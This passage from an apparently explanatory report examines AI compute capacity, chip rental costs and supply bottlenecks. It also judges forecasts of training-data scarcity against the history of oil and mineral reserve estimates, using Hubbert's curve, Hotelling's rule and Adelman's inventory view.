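| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | Early 2030 | Mid-2027 |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | Early 2029 | May 2026 |
| 128,000 tokens | 0.5 billion | Late 2026 | Before the end of 2025 |

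Including the other 60% of AI chips would multiply capacity by up to 2.5. But chips are also needed to train models and run experiments, and Epoch AI estimates that serving users takes only about a third of AI's power demand, so excluding those other uses nearly cancels the increase.

The estimates of demand are much weaker than those of supply. The range of 200 million to 4 billion assumes that the about 14 million software engineers who use AI daily all use it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. Meta's 85,000 employees processed 60 trillion tokens in a month, or roughly 1 million output tokens per person per day. The Apple figure is a reported spending limit of $300 a day for some engineers, which would buy 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. Few engineers elsewhere have such a budget, and those at Apple may not spend all of theirs.

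The tenfold growth rate is based on the tokens that Google and other providers process, so it excludes demand that they turned away. If tokens grew tenfold while capacity grew 3.4-fold, providers must have had idle chips, used smaller models or found more efficient ways to run them. Exponential View, a research newsletter, estimates that all providers together process about 5 billion tokens a second. If this includes prompts, it is less than a tenth of what the chips in the study could process, even with the longest prompts.

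Users have still run into shortages. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's capacity was not keeping up with demand, so paying customers faced usage limits and outages. Epoch AI adds that the company cut quotas at peak hours. But usage limits are partly due to flat subscription fees. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* explains that a subscriber who uses AI ten times as much costs the provider about ten times as much but pays the same fee, so a company would limit its heaviest subscribers even if it had plenty of chips. The outages and peak-hour cuts are better evidence of a shortage, though only at one company.

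### What chip rents can show

Rental prices are a separate sign of scarcity because they reflect what users will pay for a chip, and using them doesn't require counting tokens. If a dollar buys twice as much computing power every two years, competition from newer chips should lower the rent of an old one by about 29% a year. A rent that holds steady or rises suggests that demand is growing faster than supply. Rent shouldn't fall below the cost of electricity, about 15 cents an hour for an H100 at the prices in the 2024 analysis, because the owner would then do better to switch the chip off.

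Anthropic's contracts allow a rough comparison of rent with cost. Repaying $34.5 billion over five years at about 6% interest takes $8.2 billion a year. Buildings and electricity add about $2.5 billion a year for each gigawatt, if the building loans run for ten years. If a gigawatt of Google's chips matches 1.2 million H100s, as a gigawatt of Nvidia's Blackwell chips does, the cost is about $1 an hour for each H100 equivalent.

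Anthropic's deal with SpaceXAI, at up to $15 billion a year, gives a rent to compare with the estimated cost. At the full price, Anthropic would pay $5.70 an hour for each H100 equivalent if it received only Colossus 1, and $1.20 if it also received all of Colossus 2. The actual rate should lie between these, so Anthropic seems to be paying more than the estimated cost. This is consistent with a shortage but doesn't prove one, because SpaceXAI would want a profit in any market, and one contract can't show whether rents are rising.

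### Which limits yield to money?

Developers can overcome some limits within a year or two by spending more, but others take much longer. Most of the timelines below come from the 2024 analysis and may have changed since.

| What has to expand | How quickly it can grow |
|---|---|
| Chip packaging | TSMC planned to more than double its capacity during 2024 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Output was expected to double or triple in 2024, partly by converting other memory lines |
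| Data centres | Two years or less for a gigawatt |
| Gas and solar power plants | Less than two years |
| Electrical transformers | Up to two years for delivery |
| Connection of new power plants to the grid | About five years |
| Long-distance transmission lines | About ten years |
| Advanced silicon wafers | 5% to 20% more each year |

Off-grid power is attractive because a developer with its own gas plant avoids the slowest steps, and the extra cost is modest. Epoch AI calculated that building and running gas plants would add about 20% to the cost of H100s, or 40% to the cost of the chips it expected in 2030. The plants still need gas, and new pipelines can face political opposition.

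Wafer supply may be the next limit on AI chip production. Dean estimated that AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's most advanced production in 2023 but could use up to about 40% by 2027. After that, manufacturers could no longer expand AI chip production mainly by taking capacity from phones and other products. Dean expected production growth to slow from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. If chips kept improving 1.35-fold a year, the supply of new computing power would grow about 1.7-fold a year, and a tenfold increase would take more than four years instead of just under three.

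## What do methods for oil and mineral reserves show about these forecasts?

People who expect a shortage of training data often compare the data to a mine or an oilfield. Sutskever called data a fossil fuel. Fortune (2024) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote Epoch AI's 2024 estimate, compared the use of data to a "literal gold rush" that depletes a finite resource. Geologists and economists have forecast shortages of oil and ore for over a century, so their methods can be checked against a long record.

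### Sorting text the way geologists sort ore

In 1972 Vincent McKelvey, the director of the US Geological Survey, proposed classifying minerals by how certain geologists are that they exist and by whether extracting them would be profitable. The standard version of this system is *Principles of a Resource/Reserve Classification for Minerals* (1980), by the US Bureau of Mines and the US Geological Survey.

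A resource is material that producers can extract profitably now or might be able to later. Reserves are the part they could extract at a profit on the date of the estimate. Known material that was not profitable to extract on that date is a marginal reserve if it was close to profitable, and a subeconomic resource if it wasn't. Material too poor to count as a resource is classed as "other occurrences".

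Geologists classify deposits by certainty. They call a deposit measured if they have sampled it closely, indicated if their samples are farther apart, and inferred if they assume it continues beyond the part they sampled. Undiscovered resources are deposits that they only suppose to exist. If a law forbids extraction, the material stays in the system but is labeled "restricted".

The table places text in these categories, using the median estimates and assuming that 20% of the text is usable. The amounts exclude any gain from training on the same text more than once.

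| Text | Tokens | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl after filtering | 26 trillion | Measured reserve |
| Rest of the indexed web after filtering | 76 trillion | Inferred reserve |
| Part of the two rows above that robots.txt files close to some AI crawler | 5 to 7 trillion | Restricted reserve |
| Indexed text that the filters reject | 410 trillion | Subeconomic resource or other occurrence |
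| Closed platforms and private messages | 2,600 trillion | Restricted resource, mostly inferred |

Common Crawl counts as measured because anyone can download the archive and count its pages. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that pages on the rest of the indexed web are about as long, and as often usable, as the pages researchers have sampled. About three-quarters of the reserve is therefore inferred. The measured part is smaller than Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens, so Alibaba must have filtered less strictly, repeated some text or used other sources.

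How text is classified as a reserve also depends on the developer. Pages that Google can crawl but its competitors can't are a reserve for Google and a restricted reserve for the others.

Two parts of the system don't fit text. One is the separate space for past production, which text doesn't need because training doesn't use it up. The other is discovery, because geologists find deposits that already exist, whereas people write new text. New oil also forms, but so slowly that forecasters can ignore it.

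Mining companies separate reserves from poorer ore by a cutoff grade, the lowest metal content worth processing:

$$g_c = \frac{\text{cost of mining and processing a tonne of ore}}{\text{price of a tonne of metal} \times \text{share recovered}}$$

Suppose processing a tonne of ore costs $20, copper sells for $8,000 a tonne and the plant recovers 90% of the metal. The cutoff is 20/7,200, or about 0.28%. If the price of copper halves, the cutoff doubles to 0.56% and some of the reserve becomes a subeconomic resource, although the amount of copper in the ground is the same.

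The quality cutoff for text works in a similar way, but it depends on compute instead of price. The usable stock of text can therefore grow as training runs get larger, even if nobody writes anything new.

Training on the same text several times is like recovering more oil from a known field. In the 1950s producers extracted only about a third of the oil underground, and later techniques raised that share. Repeated training similarly gets about three times as much value from the same text.

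### Hubbert's curve

M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, presented the best-known forecast of oil production at a meeting in Texas in March 1956. Hubbert reasoned in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* (1956) that production of any finite resource starts at zero and must eventually return to zero. The area under a graph of yearly production is the total ever produced, which can't exceed the amount originally in the ground.

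The United States had produced 52.5 billion barrels of oil by the start of 1956. Hubbert assumed it would eventually produce 150 billion, which left 97.5 billion. He then extended the production record with a curve, drawn so that the total area under it equalled 150 billion barrels, and it peaked in about 1965. Raising the total to 200 billion barrels moved the peak only to about 1970.

The 1956 paper contains no equation for the curve, but later writers usually describe it as a logistic. Cumulative production $Q$ then follows

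$$Q(t) = \frac{Q_\infty}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_m)}}$$

where $Q_\infty$ is the eventual total, $k$ the early growth rate and $t_m$ the year of the peak. Yearly production is the slope of this curve:

$$P = kQ\left(1 - \frac{Q}{Q_\infty}\right)$$

Production peaks when half of the total is gone. Given a value for $Q_\infty$, two numbers from the record are enough to find the date. US output in 1955 was 2.42 billion barrels, or 4.6% of cumulative production. With a total of 150 billion barrels, 35% was already gone, so $k$ is 0.046/0.65, or 7.1% a year. The time left until the peak is

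$$\frac{1}{k}\ln\left(\frac{Q_\infty - Q}{Q}\right) = \frac{\ln(97.5/52.5)}{0.071} \approx 8.7 \text{ years}$$

which gives late 1964, almost the same as Hubbert's drawing. The table repeats the calculation for his larger total and for two estimates from 1961 that Resilience's *Our Petroleum Predicament* lists.

| Assumed US total | Peak from the logistic | Peak in Hubbert's drawing |
|---|---|---|
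| 150 billion barrels | 1964 | About 1965 |
| 200 billion barrels | 1972 | About 1970 |
| 407 billion barrels | 1992 | Not drawn |
| 507 billion barrels | 1998 | Not drawn |

All four dates fit the record up to 1956 equally well. The forecast therefore depends on the assumed total, which has to come from geology.

US oil production peaked in 1970, and Hubbert became famous for predicting it. But his prediction of that date came from the larger total, which AAPG Explorer says he reached by arbitrarily adding 50 billion barrels to allow for better technology. Hubbert presented the addition as a check on how much an error of that size would matter.

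The downward half of Hubbert's curve was less accurate. In *Fixed View Of Resource Limits Creates Undue Pessimism*, Adelman and Lynch (1997) report that US oil output in 1996 was about twice his forecast. Hubbert's 1956 paper also forecast that natural gas output would peak at about 14 trillion cubic feet a year around 1970, but output in 1996 was 20 trillion and rising.

Then companies began producing oil from shale by combining horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks the rock with high-pressure water. US crude output had fallen from 9.6 million barrels a day in 1970 to about 5 million in 2008. It passed the 1970 record in 2018 and reached about 13 million in 2024.

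Even where the forecast was right, the reason is uncertain. Adelman and Lynch ask whether US output peaked because oil was running out or because imports had become cheaper. Hubbert's method can't distinguish between these explanations. According to *On the global economic potentials and marginal costs of non-renewable resources* (2012), it treats supply as independent of demand and ignores new technology and the switch to other fuels.

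The same problem arises with text. Fitting an S-shaped curve to the largest disclosed datasets would give a ceiling of about 36 trillion tokens, which has been the record since April 2025 and is roughly an eighth of the estimated effective stock. But secrecy about dataset sizes and the shift to reinforcement learning could produce the same plateau even with plenty of text left.

### Should scarcity show up in prices?

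In 1931 the economist Harold Hotelling related scarcity to price. An owner can extract a barrel now and invest the profit, or leave it in the ground and sell it later. Owners will do some of each only if both choices pay equally well, so the profit per barrel has to rise at the rate of interest $r$:

$$p_t - c = (p_0 - c)\,e^{rt}$$

Here $p$ is the price and $c$ is the cost of extraction, which stays constant in the simplest version. At 5% interest, a profit of $20 a barrel should grow to $33 in ten years.

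Real prices have mostly not followed this pattern. *Sustainable Growth and Valuation of Mineral Reserves* (1994), by MIT economist Morris Adelman, describes a 1985 valuation of the US government's oil. The economists who made it assumed that the 1981 price would rise by 3% a year after inflation, or 43% by 1993. The price fell by about 70%, so their forecast was 4.8 times the actual price. Adelman also followed six metals from 1938 to 1990. Aluminium, lead and iron ore became significantly cheaper, and only tin became significantly more expensive. Zinc fell and copper rose, but both trends were only borderline significant.

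Hotelling's theory also implies that a barrel in the ground is worth its selling price minus the cost of producing it. In 1984 that net price was $16.67 in the United States, but companies bought and sold reserves for $6.94 a barrel. In 1992 the figures were $10.68 and $4.71.

Owners of text have even less reason to delay selling. A publisher that licenses its archive this year can license it again next year, unless it grants exclusive rights. The price of text could still rise, but for reasons other than the one Hotelling gave.

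In any case, there isn't yet a market price for training data. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, list a HarperCollins deal at $5,000 a title, 500 times the $10 a book that Packt was offered. They explain that buyers can't judge data without examining it, and that examining it lets them copy it. There were similar disputes over the quality of grain until official grades made one farmer's wheat comparable with another's, but text has no such grades.

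### Reserves as inventory

Adelman rejected the idea of a fixed stock. He compared an oil company's reserves to goods in a warehouse. The company pays to explore and drill, which adds barrels to the inventory, and then sells them. It stops adding barrels when the next one costs more than buyers will pay, and in his view whatever remains underground has no economic importance. An estimate of the ultimate total is therefore an implicit forecast of future costs, prices and knowledge.

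On this view, the ratio of reserves to production shows how far ahead companies have found it worthwhile to prove oil, not when the oil will run out. US companies had reserves for about 12 years of production in 1956, 9 years in 1984 and 10 years in 1992. They had little reason to spend money proving oil that they wouldn't sell for decades.

Adelman preferred to measure scarcity by the cost of replacing a barrel. If oil were running short, companies would have to spend more to develop each new barrel and pay more for barrels others had already developed. Between 1984 and 1992, US development cost fell from $3.84 to $2.87 a barrel, and the value of reserves fell too. He warned against concluding much from any two years, but in *Mineral Depletion, with Special Reference to Petroleum* (1990) he found that development costs had been stable worldwide since 1955.

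Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, come closest to applying this test to text. They estimate what it would cost to pay people to write a training dataset again from scratch, at 30 words a minute and $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage of 167 countries. A trillion tokens is about 0.8 trillion words, so the cost is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 10^{12}}{30 \times 60} \times \$3.85 \approx \$1.7 \text{ billion}$$

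This estimate is deliberately low because it allows no time for thought or research. The same method gives a value of $85,560 for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, whose fifteenth edition cost $32 million to produce.

| Source of another trillion tokens | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Synthetic text from GPT-4o at 2024 prices | $7.5 million |
| Books licensed at $10 each | $40 million |
| New writing at the minimum wage | $1.7 billion |
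| Books licensed at $5,000 each | $20 billion |
| New writing at *Britannica*'s cost per word | $640 billion |

The first row comes from Interconnects' *We aren’t running out of training data*, which argues that only openly available data is running out. The data in the rows differs greatly in quality, and synthetic text can't replace human text token for token.

The result of the test is mixed for text. Developers once collected almost all of their text cheaply from the web and now pay for some of it, which suggests that more of the cheapest grade is becoming harder to get. But no developer is paying writers to replace the web's text. Kandpal and Raffel find that, for most of the 64 models they studied, paying people to write the training data again would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model.

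Adelman's inventory therefore describes purchased books and commissioned writing well, but it describes the existing web poorly, because people wrote those pages for their own reasons and not because developers paid them. Developers could also get less warning from rising costs than oil companies do. An oil company usually has to spend a little more on each new well as a field declines. A crawler can fetch the last good page about as cheaply as the first, and then the developer suddenly needs a more expensive source.

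### Where new reserves came from

The table compares early estimates of reserves with later production and remaining reserves. Adelman reports the figures for the Persian Gulf, the United States and California's Kern River field. Adelman and Lynch report those for countries outside OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel. The last column is the sum of production and remaining reserves, divided by the early estimate.

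| Area | First estimate | Produced since | Reserves left | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kern River | 54 million barrels (1942) | 736 million | 970 million (1986) | 32 |
| Countries outside OPEC | 29 billion (1944) | 433 billion | 231 billion (1995) | 23 |
| Persian Gulf | 16 billion (1944) | 188 billion | 663 billion (1993) | 53 |
| United States without Alaska | 13 billion (1930) | 130 billion | 17 billion (about 1990) | 11 |

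Much of this growth came from fields that were already known. From 1966 to 1977, US companies added 19 billion barrels to their reserves, 17 billion of them in fields they had found before 1966. In 1944, a mission estimated that fields in the Persian Gulf held 16 billion barrels of proved reserves and another 5 billion of probable reserves. By 1975, the same fields had produced 42 billion barrels and had 74 billion left, for a total more than five times the 1944 estimate.

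Better technique and local knowledge did more. The Kern River field was 43 years old when the first estimate in the table was made, and it produced almost 14 times the estimated amount over the next 44 years. In England, the developer of the Wytch field had planned to build an artificial island to reach oil under the sea, but instead drilled sideways from the shore for 56% less money.

Higher prices can also turn poor deposits into reserves, but they can't explain all of the growth. Inflation-adjusted oil prices fell by about 75% in the 15 years or so before 1997, yet production outside OPEC grew, so falling costs must have outweighed falling prices.

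World totals show the same pattern over a longer period. In 1980 the world had about 680 billion barrels of proved reserves, enough for 30 years at that year's rate of production. In 2020 it had about 1,730 billion, or more than 50 years' worth, even though it had produced over 1,000 billion barrels in between. Some of the increase is doubtful, because OPEC members had an incentive to overstate their reserves to get higher production quotas.

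Reserves also grew because countries reclassified oil that geologists already knew about. Adelman and Lynch wrote in 1997 that Canada and Venezuela had huge amounts of heavy oil, of which only a negligible fraction counted as proved. Both countries later moved much of it into their reserves, and together they account for roughly two-fifths of the increase in world reserves since 1980.

Phosphate rock, the main source of phosphorus for fertiliser, changed category even faster. The US Geological Survey put world reserves at 16 billion tonnes at the start of 2010 and at 65 billion a year later. Mines produced roughly 170 million tonnes a year, so the static life rose from about 94 years to about 380. Most of the increase was in Morocco and Western Sahara, where the estimate rose from 5.7 billion to 50 billion tonnes. The International Fertilizer Development Center had reviewed published data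 on deposits that geologists had known about for decades, and concluded that far more of the rock was worth mining. Critics objected that the review used a looser definition of reserves than the Survey's, so part of the increase may come from the change in definition.

New definitions can also shrink a reserve. Hubbert noted that earlier estimates of the world's coal had been about 6,000 billion tonnes. Leaving out thin and deep seams reduced this to 5,000 billion, and allowing for the half that miners leave behind reduced it to 2,500 billion.

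The 30-fold revision of the estimated text stock between 2022 and 2024 is closest to the phosphate case, because most of it came from reclassifying known web text and the rest from better technique. Discovery and price played almost no part.

### What the pessimists got right

Hubbert underestimated US oil, but many of his opponents were much further off. His forecasts led to a long dispute with McKelvey, whose agency, the US Geological Survey, gave far higher figures, according to *M. King Hubbert, "Peak Oil," and U.S. Energy Policy*. By 1996 the United States had produced about 170 billion barrels, and the Survey then estimated that the eventual total would be 250 billion. Hubbert's estimate of 200 billion was much closer to that than the 1961 estimates of 407 to 507 billion.

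*The Limits to Growth* is also more defensible than its reputation suggests. At 1970 rates of use, the oil reserves it listed would have lasted 31 years, or 20 if use grew by 3.9% a year. The book also gave a figure of 50 years for five times the reserves, to allow for expected discoveries, but critics often present the 20-year figure as a failed prediction. Oil has outlasted these estimates partly because demand grew by little more than 1% a year after 1972.

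Graham Turner, of Australia's national science agency, found in 2008 that 30 years of data had followed the book's standard scenario fairly closely. This only weakly supports the book's account of resources, because the scenario's decline comes later in the century, but it shows that the early criticism was premature.

Some costs did rise. Tin became more expensive over Adelman's 50-year period, and copper miners now dig ore with so little metal that earlier miners would have discarded it. The price of oil rose from about $20 a barrel in 1997, when Adelman and Lynch called the near-term indicators favourable, to more than $140 in 2008. Shale oil later brought the price down, but consumers paid high prices for years while producers developed the new supply.

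A large resource may also never become a reserve. Hubbert counted about 1,000 billion barrels in US oil shale, a rock that must be heated to yield oil. Adelman and Lynch observed that oil shale had been promising for a century, without success. The shale boom drew on a different kind of deposit, liquid oil trapped in dense rock, which hardly appeared in the old forecasts. Adelman and Lynch also conceded that "no law" guarantees that knowledge will keep ahead of depletion.

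In *Is AI About to Run Out of Data?* (2024), the historian Niall Ferguson and John-Clark Levin argue that only cheap data is running out, and that higher prices will lead companies to collect the rest, just as higher oil prices led companies to drill for more expensive oil. They point out that search engines can't reach 96% to 99.8% of online data, and that about 90% of the material in collections such as the Smithsonian's is not digitised. They describe the "proven reserves" of expensive data as orders of magnitude larger than what developers have used.

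Most of that material isn't a reserve by the geologists' definition. Companies hold much of it in private databases, medical records and cloud storage, where the law restricts its use, and nobody has tested how much of it would improve a language model. Until someone tests it, it counts as a restricted or subeconomic resource. Ferguson and Levin are right that demand can bring some of it into use, as the bulk purchases of old books show.

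### Does oil's escape apply to text?

The large increases in oil reserves shown in the table took decades and correspond to growth of 4% to 8% a year. Reserves could keep up with world demand because it grew at a similar rate before the 1970s and much more slowly afterwards. By contrast, Villalobos and colleagues assumed that training datasets grow by 140% a year.

At that rate, if the effective stock of text grew by 8% a year, as Persian Gulf oil did, full use would come only about four months later. If datasets instead keep growing at the slower rate seen since 2024, about 1.4-fold a year, the same growth in the stock would delay full use by almost two years. The history of oil is therefore more reassuring now than in 2024, mainly because demand for text seems to have slowed.

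Researchers can also change which text they count as usable much faster than companies can open new oilfields, as the 2024 revision showed. But the largest gain of this kind can happen only once, because the estimate now includes all usable web text. Another 30-fold increase would have to come from private data, other media or much better training methods.

The greatest difference from oil is that training doesn't use text up. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, consider the comparison with oil misleading for this reason, and add that data goes out of date. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that data can lose value in other ways. For example, if test questions leak into training data, the test no longer measures what a model can do.

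Using data depletes it in one case. The owner of sensitive records, such as a hospital, can let outsiders learn from them through differential privacy, which adds random noise to every result so that it reveals little about any one person. Each result still reveals something, so the owner sets a total "privacy budget". If the budget is 10 units and every query uses 0.1, the owner has to stop after 100 queries. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that each buyer's queries then leave fewer for everyone else, as with oil. If AI developers turn to private data under such rules, they would be depleting a limited supply.

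### Chips as equipment

AI chips are closer to factory machines than to ore. Companies build, use and replace them, so the installed stock $K$ changes according to

$$K_{t+1} = (1 - d)K_t + I_t$$

where $d$ is the share that owners retire each year and $I$ is the number of new chips they install. A forecast of compute is a forecast of investment and retirement. The Bureau of Economic Analysis describes a way to treat oil reserves like this in the US national accounts, with new reserves as investment and extraction as depletion. Adelman's view of oil thus makes it resemble chips, and his advice to watch the cost of the next unit suits chips better than it suits the web.

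Fitting Hubbert's curve to chip sales would be a mistake for the same reason. Adelman showed that production of vinyl records and mainframe computers had followed similar curves. Production fell because buyers had moved on to something better, not because the world had run out of either product. He also cited IBM's expectation that mainframe production would cease by the end of the 1990s, but IBM still makes mainframes.

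Oil is a useful comparison for the price of compute, since both industries sell a flow of output. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) draws up a supply-and-demand balance for the world's token production, much as an analyst would for barrels of oil. Axios' *The 2010s oil bust could tell us AI's future* (2025) quotes the commodities analyst Jeff Currie, who compares AI data centres with the shale companies that suffered when oil prices collapsed. In his comparison, cheap Chinese computing would hurt American providers as cheap Saudi oil hurt shale. Forecasts that data or compute will run out leave aside this risk of oversupply.

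A shortage of text could itself help to cause such a glut. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) calculates how much a developer should spend on training when it has only $D$ tokens of data. The most profitable spending is proportional to

$$\frac{D^2}{E}$$

where $E$ is the amount of computation a dollar buys. This is plausible, because the compute for compute-optimal training also grows with $D^2$. If text grows by 5% a year and a dollar buys twice as much computation every two years, the best spending falls by about 22% a year. Current spending keeps rising, which according to the paper would not be profit-optimal if data were the limit. Developers therefore seem to expect more data, better ways to use it or other uses for their chips.

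Some of the fuel that powers the chips does run out. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) simulates the world's stocks of coal, oil, gas and uranium with energy demand growing by 2% a year without AI and by 15% with it. Fuel that would last 100 years at a constant rate of use would last 55 years with 2% growth and 18 years with 15%. But growth of 15% a year would multiply the world's energy use about 4.5-fold every decade, and the model holds that rate constant however scarce fuel becomes. Rising prices would slow demand long before the fuel ran out, as they slowed demand for oil in the 1970s.
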